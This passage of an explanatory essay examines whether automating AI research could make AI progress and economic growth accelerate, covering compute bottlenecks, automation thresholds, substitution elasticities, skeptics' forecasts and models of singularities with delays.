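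Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cautions that current evidence is too weak to forecast automated AI research and comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. It would help most to measure how much more progress researchers make with a more capable model when staff and computing stay the same.

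### Experiments that need more computing

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model. In 2024, an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed fixed, they would all have to share the same capacity for experiments. They could write more code and propose more ideas, but most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

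Eth and Davidson reply that software progress also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

Adding experiments to the fixed-hardware model shows how much depends on this reply. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, roughly in line with what AI companies spend on each. For simplicity, assume also that one can partly replace the other, so that

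research effort = labour^(1/3) × experiments^(2/3)

| Effect of doubling AI efficiency on the number of experiments | Research effort rises as | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | A | More than 1 |
| Rises by 41% | A^(2/3) | More than 1.5 |
| None | A^(1/3) | More than 3 |

The reply fully succeeds only in the top row, and only if r exceeds one. Here r must come from the estimates that count experiments as part of research effort, which had a weighted average of 0.80 and a maximum of 1.02. On these figures, the loop is at best borderline if the compute needed for an experiment drops as fast as the compute needed for AI labour. If it drops more slowly, the loop falls short.

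Labour and experiments may also be harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of staff and computing. When they counted all research computing, labour could replace it easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers could not make up for a lack of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence as inconclusive.

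If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better algorithms let them run a growing number of useful tests on the same chips. But if they have to test ideas in runs nearly as large as the chips allow, better algorithms mean that each run produces a more capable model, but the chips can't fit more runs. A fixed stock of chips would then allow a fixed number of useful experiments each year, no matter how many researchers there were.

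AI could also learn more per experiment by choosing better ones. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If this improvement continued, researchers would waste fewer experiments on poor ideas. Better choices would not help with questions that only a large experiment can answer.

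Internal company data do not yet show who is right. OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other limits disappear. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, computing power alone limits the pace of progress.

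Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental computing their research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. The time each training run takes separately limits how fast research can go.

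### Improvements that work only at a larger scale

Past software progress may be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware for another reason. The computing that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and many of the improvements they found in that time were valuable because training runs were getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at almost 7,000-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for gains that did not depend on scale.

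Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model. Let T be the computing available for training and C the capability of the resulting AI:

C = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million has no further effect. AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms but have no computers large enough to benefit from them. Fixing T would then stop AI from improving even if software research had very high returns.

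Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do such runs. If they expected no more chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale, and might achieve much more than the historical 2.6-fold gain. Past data cannot settle this, because training runs kept growing throughout.

Some improvements are also limited in size. If the code that performs a model's calculations uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code would only double the model's speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. AI will probably be better at improving algorithms when a computer can quickly check whether a change has worked.

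Better AI software could produce a burst of acceleration on fixed hardware that soon fades. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing, the total falls only by half. Progress would look explosive to people working on the improved process, while the other would increasingly limit overall progress.

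An acceleration could also last without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that make it useful in other work. AI could keep getting better at mathematics and software, where it can check its own answers, while improving much more slowly at jobs where results are harder to judge or training data is scarce. The growth rate of AI efficiency could then rise for years before the growth rate of world output rose similarly.

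## How much of the economy must be automated

Full automation is an extreme assumption. AI will presumably take over some tasks years before others, and people may keep a few permanently. Growth might start to accelerate long before AI can do everything, or a handful of remaining human tasks might hold back the whole economy. Which happens depends mostly on how well AI's work can substitute for the work people still do.

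### Research sectors that help one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model an economy with several research sectors, such as AI software and chip design. In the model's technological feedback loop, better chips let developers run more AI workers, some of which improve software. Better software then gets more AI work out of each chip, which speeds up chip research. In the economic feedback loop, AI raises output, and the higher output pays for more research.

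In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call growth "explosive" when its rate keeps rising, whether or not it has reached 30% a year. For growth to be explosive, the two loops together must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. Whether they are strong enough depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

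A simplified version with three kinds of technology shows how these pieces fit together. The amount of AI labour is

AI labour = software efficiency × computing per dollar × spending on computing

If AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, 1% more AI labour raises research effort there by 0.2%. The returns to chip research are about 5, so chips eventually get 1% better. Chip research alone therefore supplies another 1% of AI labour, which matches the original increase.

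Software research works the same way. In the production of goods, more AI labour raises output directly, and the economy spends part of the extra output on computing and machinery. Adding up every route gives the AI labour that eventually comes back for each 1% put in. Growth accelerates if more than 1% comes back:

m_S × r_S + m_H × r_H + m_Y + m_A × r_A / w > 1

Here m is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in a sector, and r is the returns to research there. The letters S, H, Y and A stand for software, chips (hardware), the production of goods and services, and all other technology. Labour's share of income, w, is about two thirds. Dividing by w accounts for the extra machinery that a richer economy can afford. The production term has no w because AI labour affects only labour's part of production, which cancels out the effect of the extra machinery.

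With returns of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other technology, the condition gives these thresholds when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere:

| Loops at work | AI labour returned per 1% | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technological only: AI improves software and chips, but spending on computing is fixed | 6 × m | 17% |
| Economic only: AI helps with production and other research, but only people improve software and chips | 1.48 × m | 68% |
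| Both | 7.48 × m | 13% |

If AI did production tasks but no research, the sum would be m_Y, which reaches one only when AI does every production task. Even then, growth would be exponential, as in the economy that copies its machines with unchanging technology. In this model, partial automation can make growth accelerate only if it includes research.

### Why the threshold is so low

The full model of Davidson and colleagues also gives a threshold of about 13% when AI does the same share of tasks in every sector. The threshold is low largely because chips have improved so much relative to the research put into them. If the returns to chip research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold in the simplified model would rise to 29%. Automating a chip-research task counts five times as much as automating a production task in the simplified model, and about ten times as much in the full model.

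Growth would speed up before AI reached the threshold. If each 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further 0.5% increase, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, the total increase is twice the initial one. If each 1% leads to a further 0.9%, the total is ten times the initial increase. In the full model, AI has to do only 8% of tasks to double the steady rate of growth, compared with 7% in the simplified version.

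When automation is just above the 13% threshold, growth accelerates but may take many decades to reach the singularity. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to when growth might pass 30% a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* examines growth rates using GATE, a model that simulates investment in AI and the resulting automation. With the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, but exceeds 30% only when AI has automated 50% to 70% of them.

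The most dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* is a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and everything else contributes 0.05 × 6.48, or 0.32, so the sum is 1.32. Software alone would only reach the threshold of 1, and the automation elsewhere raises the sum above it. Estimates of software returns that count experiments as a research input average about 0.8. At that value the sum is 1.12, and it stays above 1 as long as software returns exceed 0.68.

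So on these assumptions, the uncertainty about whether better software alone can sustain acceleration matters less than it might seem. But the simulation's date is much less certain than the direction of its result. The simulation extrapolates recent AI trends and leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues present it as an illustration of what is possible.

### Odds for software, chip design and chip production

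Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for Forethought, consider a later stage, when AI does all the work of improving AI. They give rough probabilities that each feedback loop would be enough to make AI progress accelerate:

| Loop | Returns (r) | Probability that it suffices alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | Around 1, possibly a little higher | About 50% |
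| AI designs better chips | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | Above 1 | About 80% |

The software figure reflects estimates of r from 0.5 to 2, after allowing for limited computing for experiments. For chip design, the note starts with r of about 5 and cuts it to 3, because human thinking is only part of the input to chip research. It doubles this to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, then reduces it to 4 because useful ideas are running out. Some experts think that today's kind of chip is close to its physical limits, which is a reason to lower r further. The note gives the chip design loop a probability of only 65%, even with r far above one, which suggests that it puts little weight on past trends continuing.

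Chip production is the loop closest to the copying economy, so its returns start at exactly one. The 80% is therefore a bet that technology will improve at least a little and that innovation will more than make up for scarcer materials, as it has in the past.

The returns from different loops add together, so a combination of loops is more likely to produce acceleration than any one alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would suffice by itself would be 96%, even without adding their returns together. Their lower figure makes sense because the same doubts apply to several loops. For example, if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research, all three would be weaker.

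These are judgements by people who have thought about the models, not frequencies from data. They leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow AI down, and they concern AI progress, not the growth of the whole economy.

### How well one task can replace another

The 13% threshold depends on an assumption about how well AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use σ% more of it relative to the other.

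When σ is one, the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out, so firms spend the same share of their money on each kind of work as before. Davidson and colleagues assume this, which implies that adding AI workers always raises output, however few people work alongside them. When σ is below one, some work remains essential. For example, a hospital with unlimited software for medical records can't use it to turn patients over in bed.

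Spending then moves towards whatever has stayed scarce, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. Farming became vastly more productive, and people now spend more of their money on healthcare, education and restaurant meals. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that if farm productivity doubled again tomorrow, it would barely change the statistics for total output.

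How much automation raises output depends heavily on σ. Suppose AI takes over 13% of tasks, at first doing as much work on them as people did and then a million times as much. If σ is one, total output rises about sixfold, and more AI would raise it further. If σ is 0.5, output can never rise by more than 15%, or 32% if the people who used to do those tasks move to the other tasks.

### The gain when most tasks become free

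The usual formula for combining tasks is

Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here y is the amount of work done on a task. Tasks bottleneck one another when ρ (rho) is negative, or equivalently when σ is below one.

Suppose people originally do every task. Then AI takes over all but a fraction f of them and does its share at no cost. For each of the free tasks, y goes to infinity and y^ρ goes to zero, so only the human tasks count towards the average. This raises output by a factor of f^(1/ρ). The workers who used to do the other tasks can also move to the remaining ones, where there are now 1/f times as many people. Multiplying the two gains gives

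total rise in output = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If people keep 10% of tasks and ρ is −1, making the other tasks free raises output tenfold. Moving all the workers into the remaining tasks raises it another tenfold, so output rises 100-fold in total. If people keep 25% of tasks and ρ is −2, the free tasks double output and moving the workers quadruples it, so output rises 8-fold.

| Share of tasks still human | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | Rise in output, σ = 0.33 (ρ = −2) |
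|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

*Without any movement of workers, the gains would be 2, 4, 10 and 100 in the first column and 1.4, 2, 3.2 and 10 in the second.*

Gains of this size could bring explosive growth for a time. A 100-fold rise within 17 years averages more than 30% a year, as does an 8-fold rise within seven. Erdil and Besiroglu call this effect of rapid automation transitory.

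Once AI does its share of tasks for free, adding more AI workers doesn't raise output, because those tasks no longer limit it. Output then depends on how much people can do in the tasks they still perform. If the number of workers is constant and they become 0.5% more productive each year, output grows by 0.5% a year. Growth slows to this rate even if it was 35% a few years earlier and accelerated while automation was spreading.

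The feedback fades well before AI work is free. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and σ is 0.5. If AI and people do the same amount of work per task, AI's tasks account for half the value of output. If AI does seven times as much work per task as people do, its tasks account for only one eighth. This share replaces m in the feedback condition because it determines how much another 1% of AI labour adds to output. The share has fallen from 50% to 12.5%, just under the 13% threshold, although AI still does half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues call this effect "endogenous dampening" and agree that bottlenecks are important.

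### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has bottlenecks too. A drug company might have AI propose thousands of compounds in a day and then wait years for the results of clinical trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much improvements in AI would speed up research on a fixed budget. If machines account for 20% of research spending, a 1% improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress by 0.2%. As the machines get better, their share of spending falls, and further improvements speed up research less.

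Even perfect AI can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, as with research on AI software. By the formula above, the ceiling is 100-fold if people still do 10% of research tasks and ρ is −1. With economy-wide returns to research of 0.32, a one-time 100-fold rise eventually makes technology only 4.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be.

The economy could then face two bottlenecks. AI would speed up research until the research tasks still done by humans held it back, and the resulting technology would raise output until the production tasks still done by humans limited output.

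### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and try to measure how much they have mattered. They set σ at 0.3, which is lower than in either column of the table. At this value, completely automating a sector that makes up 2% of the economy, as software does in the United States, would raise total output by less than 1%. Making half of all paid work infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth if the displaced workers did nothing else, and by about a half if they all moved into the remaining jobs.

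They find that US businesses have grown since 1950 mainly by using machines for more tasks, rather than by improving machines in tasks that machines already did. Machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines and people had kept improving at their actual pace, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

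This would limit an economy that can copy its machines but cannot extend what they do. However many threshing machines it built, it would still need people to drive its lorries. The measurement is weak, however. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, machines' lead over people in the whole business sector almost vanishes. When they lower σ to 0.1, the lost productivity growth falls from 87% to 57%.

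It is also hard to know what value of σ to use for the future, because past estimates come from periods when prices and quantities changed by modest amounts. Over larger changes, σ could be higher. Firms with a million free AI workers for each person might reorganise production entirely and find that they can avoid tasks that look essential. Banks needed tellers to hand out cash until they had cash machines, and now many customers hardly use cash. But σ could also be lower if firms run out of easy substitutions.

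### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

The one-time formula holds f fixed. If AI keeps taking over tasks, f keeps falling and output keeps rising. When the automated tasks are effectively free and x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year,

growth rate ≈ x / (1 − σ)

Automation has historically taken over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year, according to slides by Jones and Tonetti (2026). With σ at 0.3, that pace gives annual growth of 2.9%. For output to grow by 30% a year, AI would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, more than eight times the historical pace.

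A constant x makes growth exponential, even though the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) similarly argues that, with Baumol's effect, an economy can grow at a steady rate under nearly complete automation, and capital's share of income can stay well below 100%. When AI automates research instead of production, the same effect can prevent growth from accelerating without limit.

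For growth to keep accelerating, x has to keep rising. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, and the sceptics' own formula implies the same. The dispute over bottlenecks is therefore about whether AI can keep automating the remaining tasks at an increasing rate, given that those tasks are presumably the hardest to automate.

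Jones and Tonetti build a model that generates the pace of automation rather than taking it as given. Research improves machines, firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people, and the higher output funds more research. They run the model once with machines improving as fast as they have in US business generally, and once with machines throughout the economy improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

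| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| AI labour's feedback measure (acceleration without limit needs more than 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

*The last row describes the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.*

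In the computer-industry case, the model reaches a singularity shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The singularity can occur even if the share of tasks that need people never quite reaches zero, as long as it shrinks fast enough. Hyperbolic growth therefore does not require full automation, even in a model with strong bottlenecks.

In the US business case, growth speeds up very slowly towards a steady rate of about 19% a year, which is exponential and below the explosive threshold. By 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than if growth had never sped up. The feedback measure of 0.95 is so close to one that a small error in any input could change the long-run outcome from exponential to hyperbolic. For the next 75 years, the model's growth path is almost the same whether machines eventually do all tasks or never do the last 3%.

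If humans permanently kept 3% of tasks, the acceleration would end, but output could grow a great deal first. By the same ChatGPT-based count, machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. If σ is 0.3 and workers are equally productive at every task, as in the simulation, reducing the human share from 19% to 3% and making all machine work free would raise output about 18-fold. That is equivalent to almost 11 years of growth at 30% a year.

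*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. But the two groups could agree on σ and still disagree about how fast machines will improve. An AI researcher who expects a system that can do any job within ten years won't learn much from a simulation based on the replacement of typists and welders since 1950. An economist can reply that earlier machines also seemed likely to take over far more work than they did.

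Most ways of automating more tasks require better technology, so that AI systems can do work they couldn't do before or do it cheaply enough. The one exception is an economy where machines can already do every task but cost more than human workers. Such an economy can automate the remaining tasks by investing, even if its technology never changes. As it builds more machines, labour becomes scarcer and wages rise, until firms find it cheaper to use machines for those tasks too. This works only if investment stays profitable along the way. Once machines do every task, this process can no longer accelerate growth.

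### The case against double-digit growth soon

Some AI company staff expect annual growth of 10% to 15%, and others expect the economy to double every year at some point in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep exploding but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

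They first ask readers to think about income levels. People who expect to be twice as rich in 15 years expect growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on intuition, but it isn't evidence against fast growth by itself, since most people in 1800 would presumably have dismissed a forecast of today's incomes too.

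Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model produces double-digit growth once capital can replace labour. They argue that the model implicitly assumes five things: AI automates work quickly across the whole economy; people keep spending heavily on the things AI automates; somebody buys the output and firms invest to produce it; AI-enabled cyber attacks do not destroy too much; and automated research leads to explosive technological progress.

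The assumption about spending is another form of the bottleneck argument, and it covers bottlenecks that better AI may not remove. Many jobs are messy in ways that task lists miss. Some goods depend on scarce physical inputs. People may also want a human to provide certain services, such as teaching, care or live performance, because the person is part of what they are buying. If a large share of spending goes to such services, total output will grow slowly even if AI could do the work well.

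The usual reply is that automation will keep advancing. This is a strong reply for messy jobs, where each improvement in AI and robots can reduce the human share of the work, but it doesn't help with services for which people insist on a human. For those, a better reply is that people may insist less as the price gap between human and automated services grows. Someone who prefers a human tutor might still choose an AI tutor that costs a thousandth as much. Nobody knows how much spending would stay with human providers despite the gap.

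Demand limits fast growth less than it first appears to, because output can be invested instead of consumed. Robots can build factories, power plants and more robots before consumers want thousands of times more goods. But firms will invest only if they expect to sell something eventually. If most people lost their wages and the owners of capital wanted little more for themselves, the economy could grow much more slowly than its technology allowed.

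Double-digit growth does not require the last assumption, explosive progress in technology, if AI can do all the work and AI workers are cheap enough. Such progress becomes necessary, or at least very helpful, when automation is partial, because better technology then has to keep removing bottlenecks. Double-digit growth therefore depends mostly on the first two assumptions, which are also the hardest to test before AI systems have spread through ordinary workplaces.

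Anthropic's published scenarios use a task-based model with much bolder assumptions. In the most extreme one, as Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes it, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, improves its own successors and spreads rapidly through businesses. The model then puts US output in 2030 at $44.4 trillion, almost a third more than without AI, with growth reaching 15% a year. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but firms don't use it for everything it can do, and output is 8.3% higher than without AI. Physical work, such as much of nursing, still needs people. Even near-complete automation of knowledge work therefore produces only about half the growth rate that counts as explosive, at least in the years the model covers.

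Moll has bet money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the bet favours the fast-growth side if the chance of such a year is above 20%. One such year would win the bet for that side, even if it came from a burst of automation and growth fell back the year after.

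## Why accelerating growth need not reach a singularity

If AI does every task and technology keeps improving as the economy grows, growth accelerates. Output may still be finite at every date, as in the economy whose first doublings took two years, one year, eight months and six months.

Most of the models so far leave out growth that accelerates without reaching a singularity, because they use a power law, under which all growth faster than exponential ends in one. Ord tried other formulas and found a narrow range that allows such growth. The range becomes much wider once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

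### Adding up the time

Ord starts from the general equation

dA/dt = f(A)

Here A is any quantity that contributes to its own growth, such as AI capability or the size of an economy, and f is how fast A grows at each level. f can have any shape as long as it stays positive.

The percentage growth rate is f(A)/A, so growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. A singularity also requires the whole climb to infinity to take a finite time. As with the hyperbolic equation, adding up the time that each small rise takes gives

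time to the singularity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If this integral is infinite, there is no singularity.

Suppose f(A) = A × log A, with natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate is log A, which has no upper limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to climb from A₀ to A is log(log A) − log(log A₀), which also has no upper limit, so A does not become infinite at any finite time. This time increases so slowly with A that A still grows enormously in a short time. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so log A grows exponentially.

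An economy follows this equation if it can copy its machines at constant returns and its productivity rises only with the logarithm of its size. Suppose it has a million machines and grows by 30% a year. Its growth rate reaches 60% when it has a trillion machines and 120% when it has a trillion trillion. Each doubling of the growth rate takes 32 years. On the hyperbolic path that follows from US estimates of the returns to research, the first doubling takes about seven years and the second about three and a half. Productivity in the logarithmic economy rises by a constant 2.2% a year, so the economy grows much like one in which human researchers improve the robots at a steady pace.

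A small change in how growth depends on A can determine whether there is a singularity. If growth is proportional to (log A)^1.01 instead of log A, the integral is finite and there is a singularity, but in the economy with a million machines it would be about 4,600 years away. With (log A)², it would be 46 years away. Technology can therefore produce a singularity even if it improves more slowly than any power of the economy's size, though growth is then not strictly hyperbolic.

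Ord considers A × log A plausible when its two parts have different causes. If A is the number of AI researchers, each researcher's contribution might grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number as the others' work accumulates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work, this can easily cancel out an effect as weak as a logarithm. Ord would regard A × log A as little more than a curiosity if improvements fed back instantly.

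### When each round takes time

Developers have to train an AI system before it can help design the next one, and a factory has to finish a robot before the robot can build anything, so improvement comes in steps. The same is true of audio feedback. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length.

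Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Suppose every round takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would reach a singularity after six months. With yearly rounds it never does, because only a finite number of rounds have happened by any date and each has added a finite amount. The same is true however large the finite gains are, as long as the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum greater than zero.

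A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to finish before some date, so the lengths of the rounds must have a finite sum. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly for this, but rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on would all be over in less than 20 months. Ord proves that the only other requirement is that the gains add up to infinity, which they can do even if each round adds the same small amount.

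| Length of rounds (years) | Gain per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 2×, 2×, 2×, … | Exponential |
| 2, 2, 2, … | 2×, 4×, 8×, … | Accelerates, no singularity |
| 2, 1, 2/3, … | 2×, 2×, 2×, … | Accelerates, no singularity |
| 2, 1, 1/2, … | 2×, 2×, 2×, … | Singularity after 4 years |
| 2, 1, 1/2, … | +1, +1, +1, … | Singularity after 4 years |

Larger gains cannot produce a singularity if the rounds don't shorten quickly enough. Suppose each round takes two years and the gains are 2×, 4×, 8× and so on. The doubling time falls from two years to one year and then to eight months, and it keeps falling towards zero. But only a finite number of two-year rounds fit into any finite period, so the total gain by any date is finite.

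### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The series of two years, one year and half a year is Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that twice as many computer scientists would halve it in two years. A fixed yearly budget for AI scientists then buys more of them each year as computing gets cheaper.

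If the annual budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the number of scientists would become infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. The size of the budget matters so little because the price of an AI scientist keeps falling. If the price stayed fixed, the budget would add the same number of AI scientists each year, and growth would only be linear. Efficiency gains therefore drive the model's singularity, even though spending never increases.

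Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers invented radically new technologies, such as the transistor. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. His model also leaves out the rising difficulty of research. Including it at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate for chips would delay the model's singularity without removing it.

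Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, simplified the loop further. Each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed, the growth rate of that speed is proportional to the speed itself, so growth is hyperbolic. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote that he was surprised that raising the exponent in a growth equation from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Any exponent above 1 also produces one, but the singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1.

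According to Ord, Moravec also realised that machine speed does not have to rise exponentially for growth to reach a singularity. The rounds shrink quickly enough if the tenth generation of machines is a hundred times as fast as the first and the hundredth is ten thousand times as fast, but not if those generations are only ten and a hundred times as fast.

### More machines or faster rounds

Growth can reach a singularity only if efficiency gains shorten each round of improvement. Suppose better software lets a data centre run twice as many AI researchers. They might find more improvements in each round, but if each round ends with a three-month training run, it will still take at least three months. Running the same researchers at twice the speed would shorten the time they spend thinking but not the training run.

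The same distinction applies to factories. A plant that adds a second assembly line delivers twice as many robots a day, but each robot takes just as long to build. The growth equations in earlier sections include only the number of robots built a day. For growth to reach a singularity, the time between starting to build a robot and putting it to work would also have to fall towards zero.

Ord thinks accelerating growth is very unlikely to reach a singularity. An AI agent might rewrite the code that organises its own work in seconds, but better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. The quickest feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of useful changes unless the slower ones also advanced. Even if automation greatly shortened every loop,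 each might still have a minimum length.

### Delays in building machines

An economy that copies its machines with unchanging technology has no singularity for delays to remove, but they do make it grow more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting investment adjust gradually to saving:

dI/dt = η × (sY − I)

I is the investment that actually adds to the stock of machines, and sY is what the economy saves. The higher η (eta) is, the faster investment responds. At η = 1 a year, it moves halfway to a new level in about eight months. If output is a times the stock of machines, the economy settles at

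growth rate = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4sa/η) − 1)

Without delays, the growth rate would be s × a. If s × a is 30% and the delay, η, is one year, the formula gives 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the typical delay is probably a few years. With a delay of 3.3 years, growth would fall to 18.5% a year, still exponential but no longer explosive. They consider this a smaller uncertainty than how much the economy saves and how productive its machines are.

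In that model, part of each investment becomes usable machinery almost immediately. The result changes if every machine takes exactly a year to build. The growth rate g must then satisfy g = s × a × e^(−g), because today's new machines come from savings made a year ago, when the economy was smaller.

| Growth without delays | Investment adjusts gradually (η = 1) | Every machine takes one year |
|---|---|---|
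| 30% | 24% | 24% |
| 300% | 130% | 105% |
| 3,000% | 500% | 249% |

*All rates are compounded continuously.*

At 30%, the two kinds of delay have almost the same effect, but their effects diverge as technology improves. With gradual adjustment, growth rises roughly as the square root of what it would be without delays. If productivity rises as a power of the economy's size, the growth rate does too, but with half the exponent, so the singularity comes later. With a fixed building time, growth rises only roughly as the logarithm of productivity. The economy then follows an equation like A × log A, which has no singularity.

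Whether growth can reach a singularity depends on the shortest time in which the economy can build a useful machine, not the average time. Engineers may be able to cut the construction time of a power plant from five years to one, but that would only let the economy accelerate for longer before the delay limited its growth.

### Delays in deploying better AI

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI research. In their model, an improvement helps with further research only after a deployment lag, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest technology. Their example reaches a singularity after about 17 months without the lag. Any fixed lag, however short, prevents the singularity, whatever the returns. If the returns are above one, the logarithm of AI efficiency eventually grows exponentially.

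With returns of 1.39 and a three-month lag, this logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months once growth has settled into the pattern. That is fast enough that the lack of a vertical asymptote would matter little to people living through it. A system already a hundred times as efficient as at the start would be ten thousand times as efficient 6.4 months later and a hundred million times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

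The proof assumes that all AI research labour has to wait for deployment, so it does not cover a system that can use some of its discoveries immediately. If that immediate feedback were strong enough by itself, a singularity could still occur.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related speed limit. He defines a reproduction number R, like the one for an epidemic, which compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If R is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More computing or more researchers can speed up this growth, but its rate can't exceed ln R divided by the length of the cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Cutting the cycle to three months raises the limit to about fivefold.

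### From human speed to machine speed

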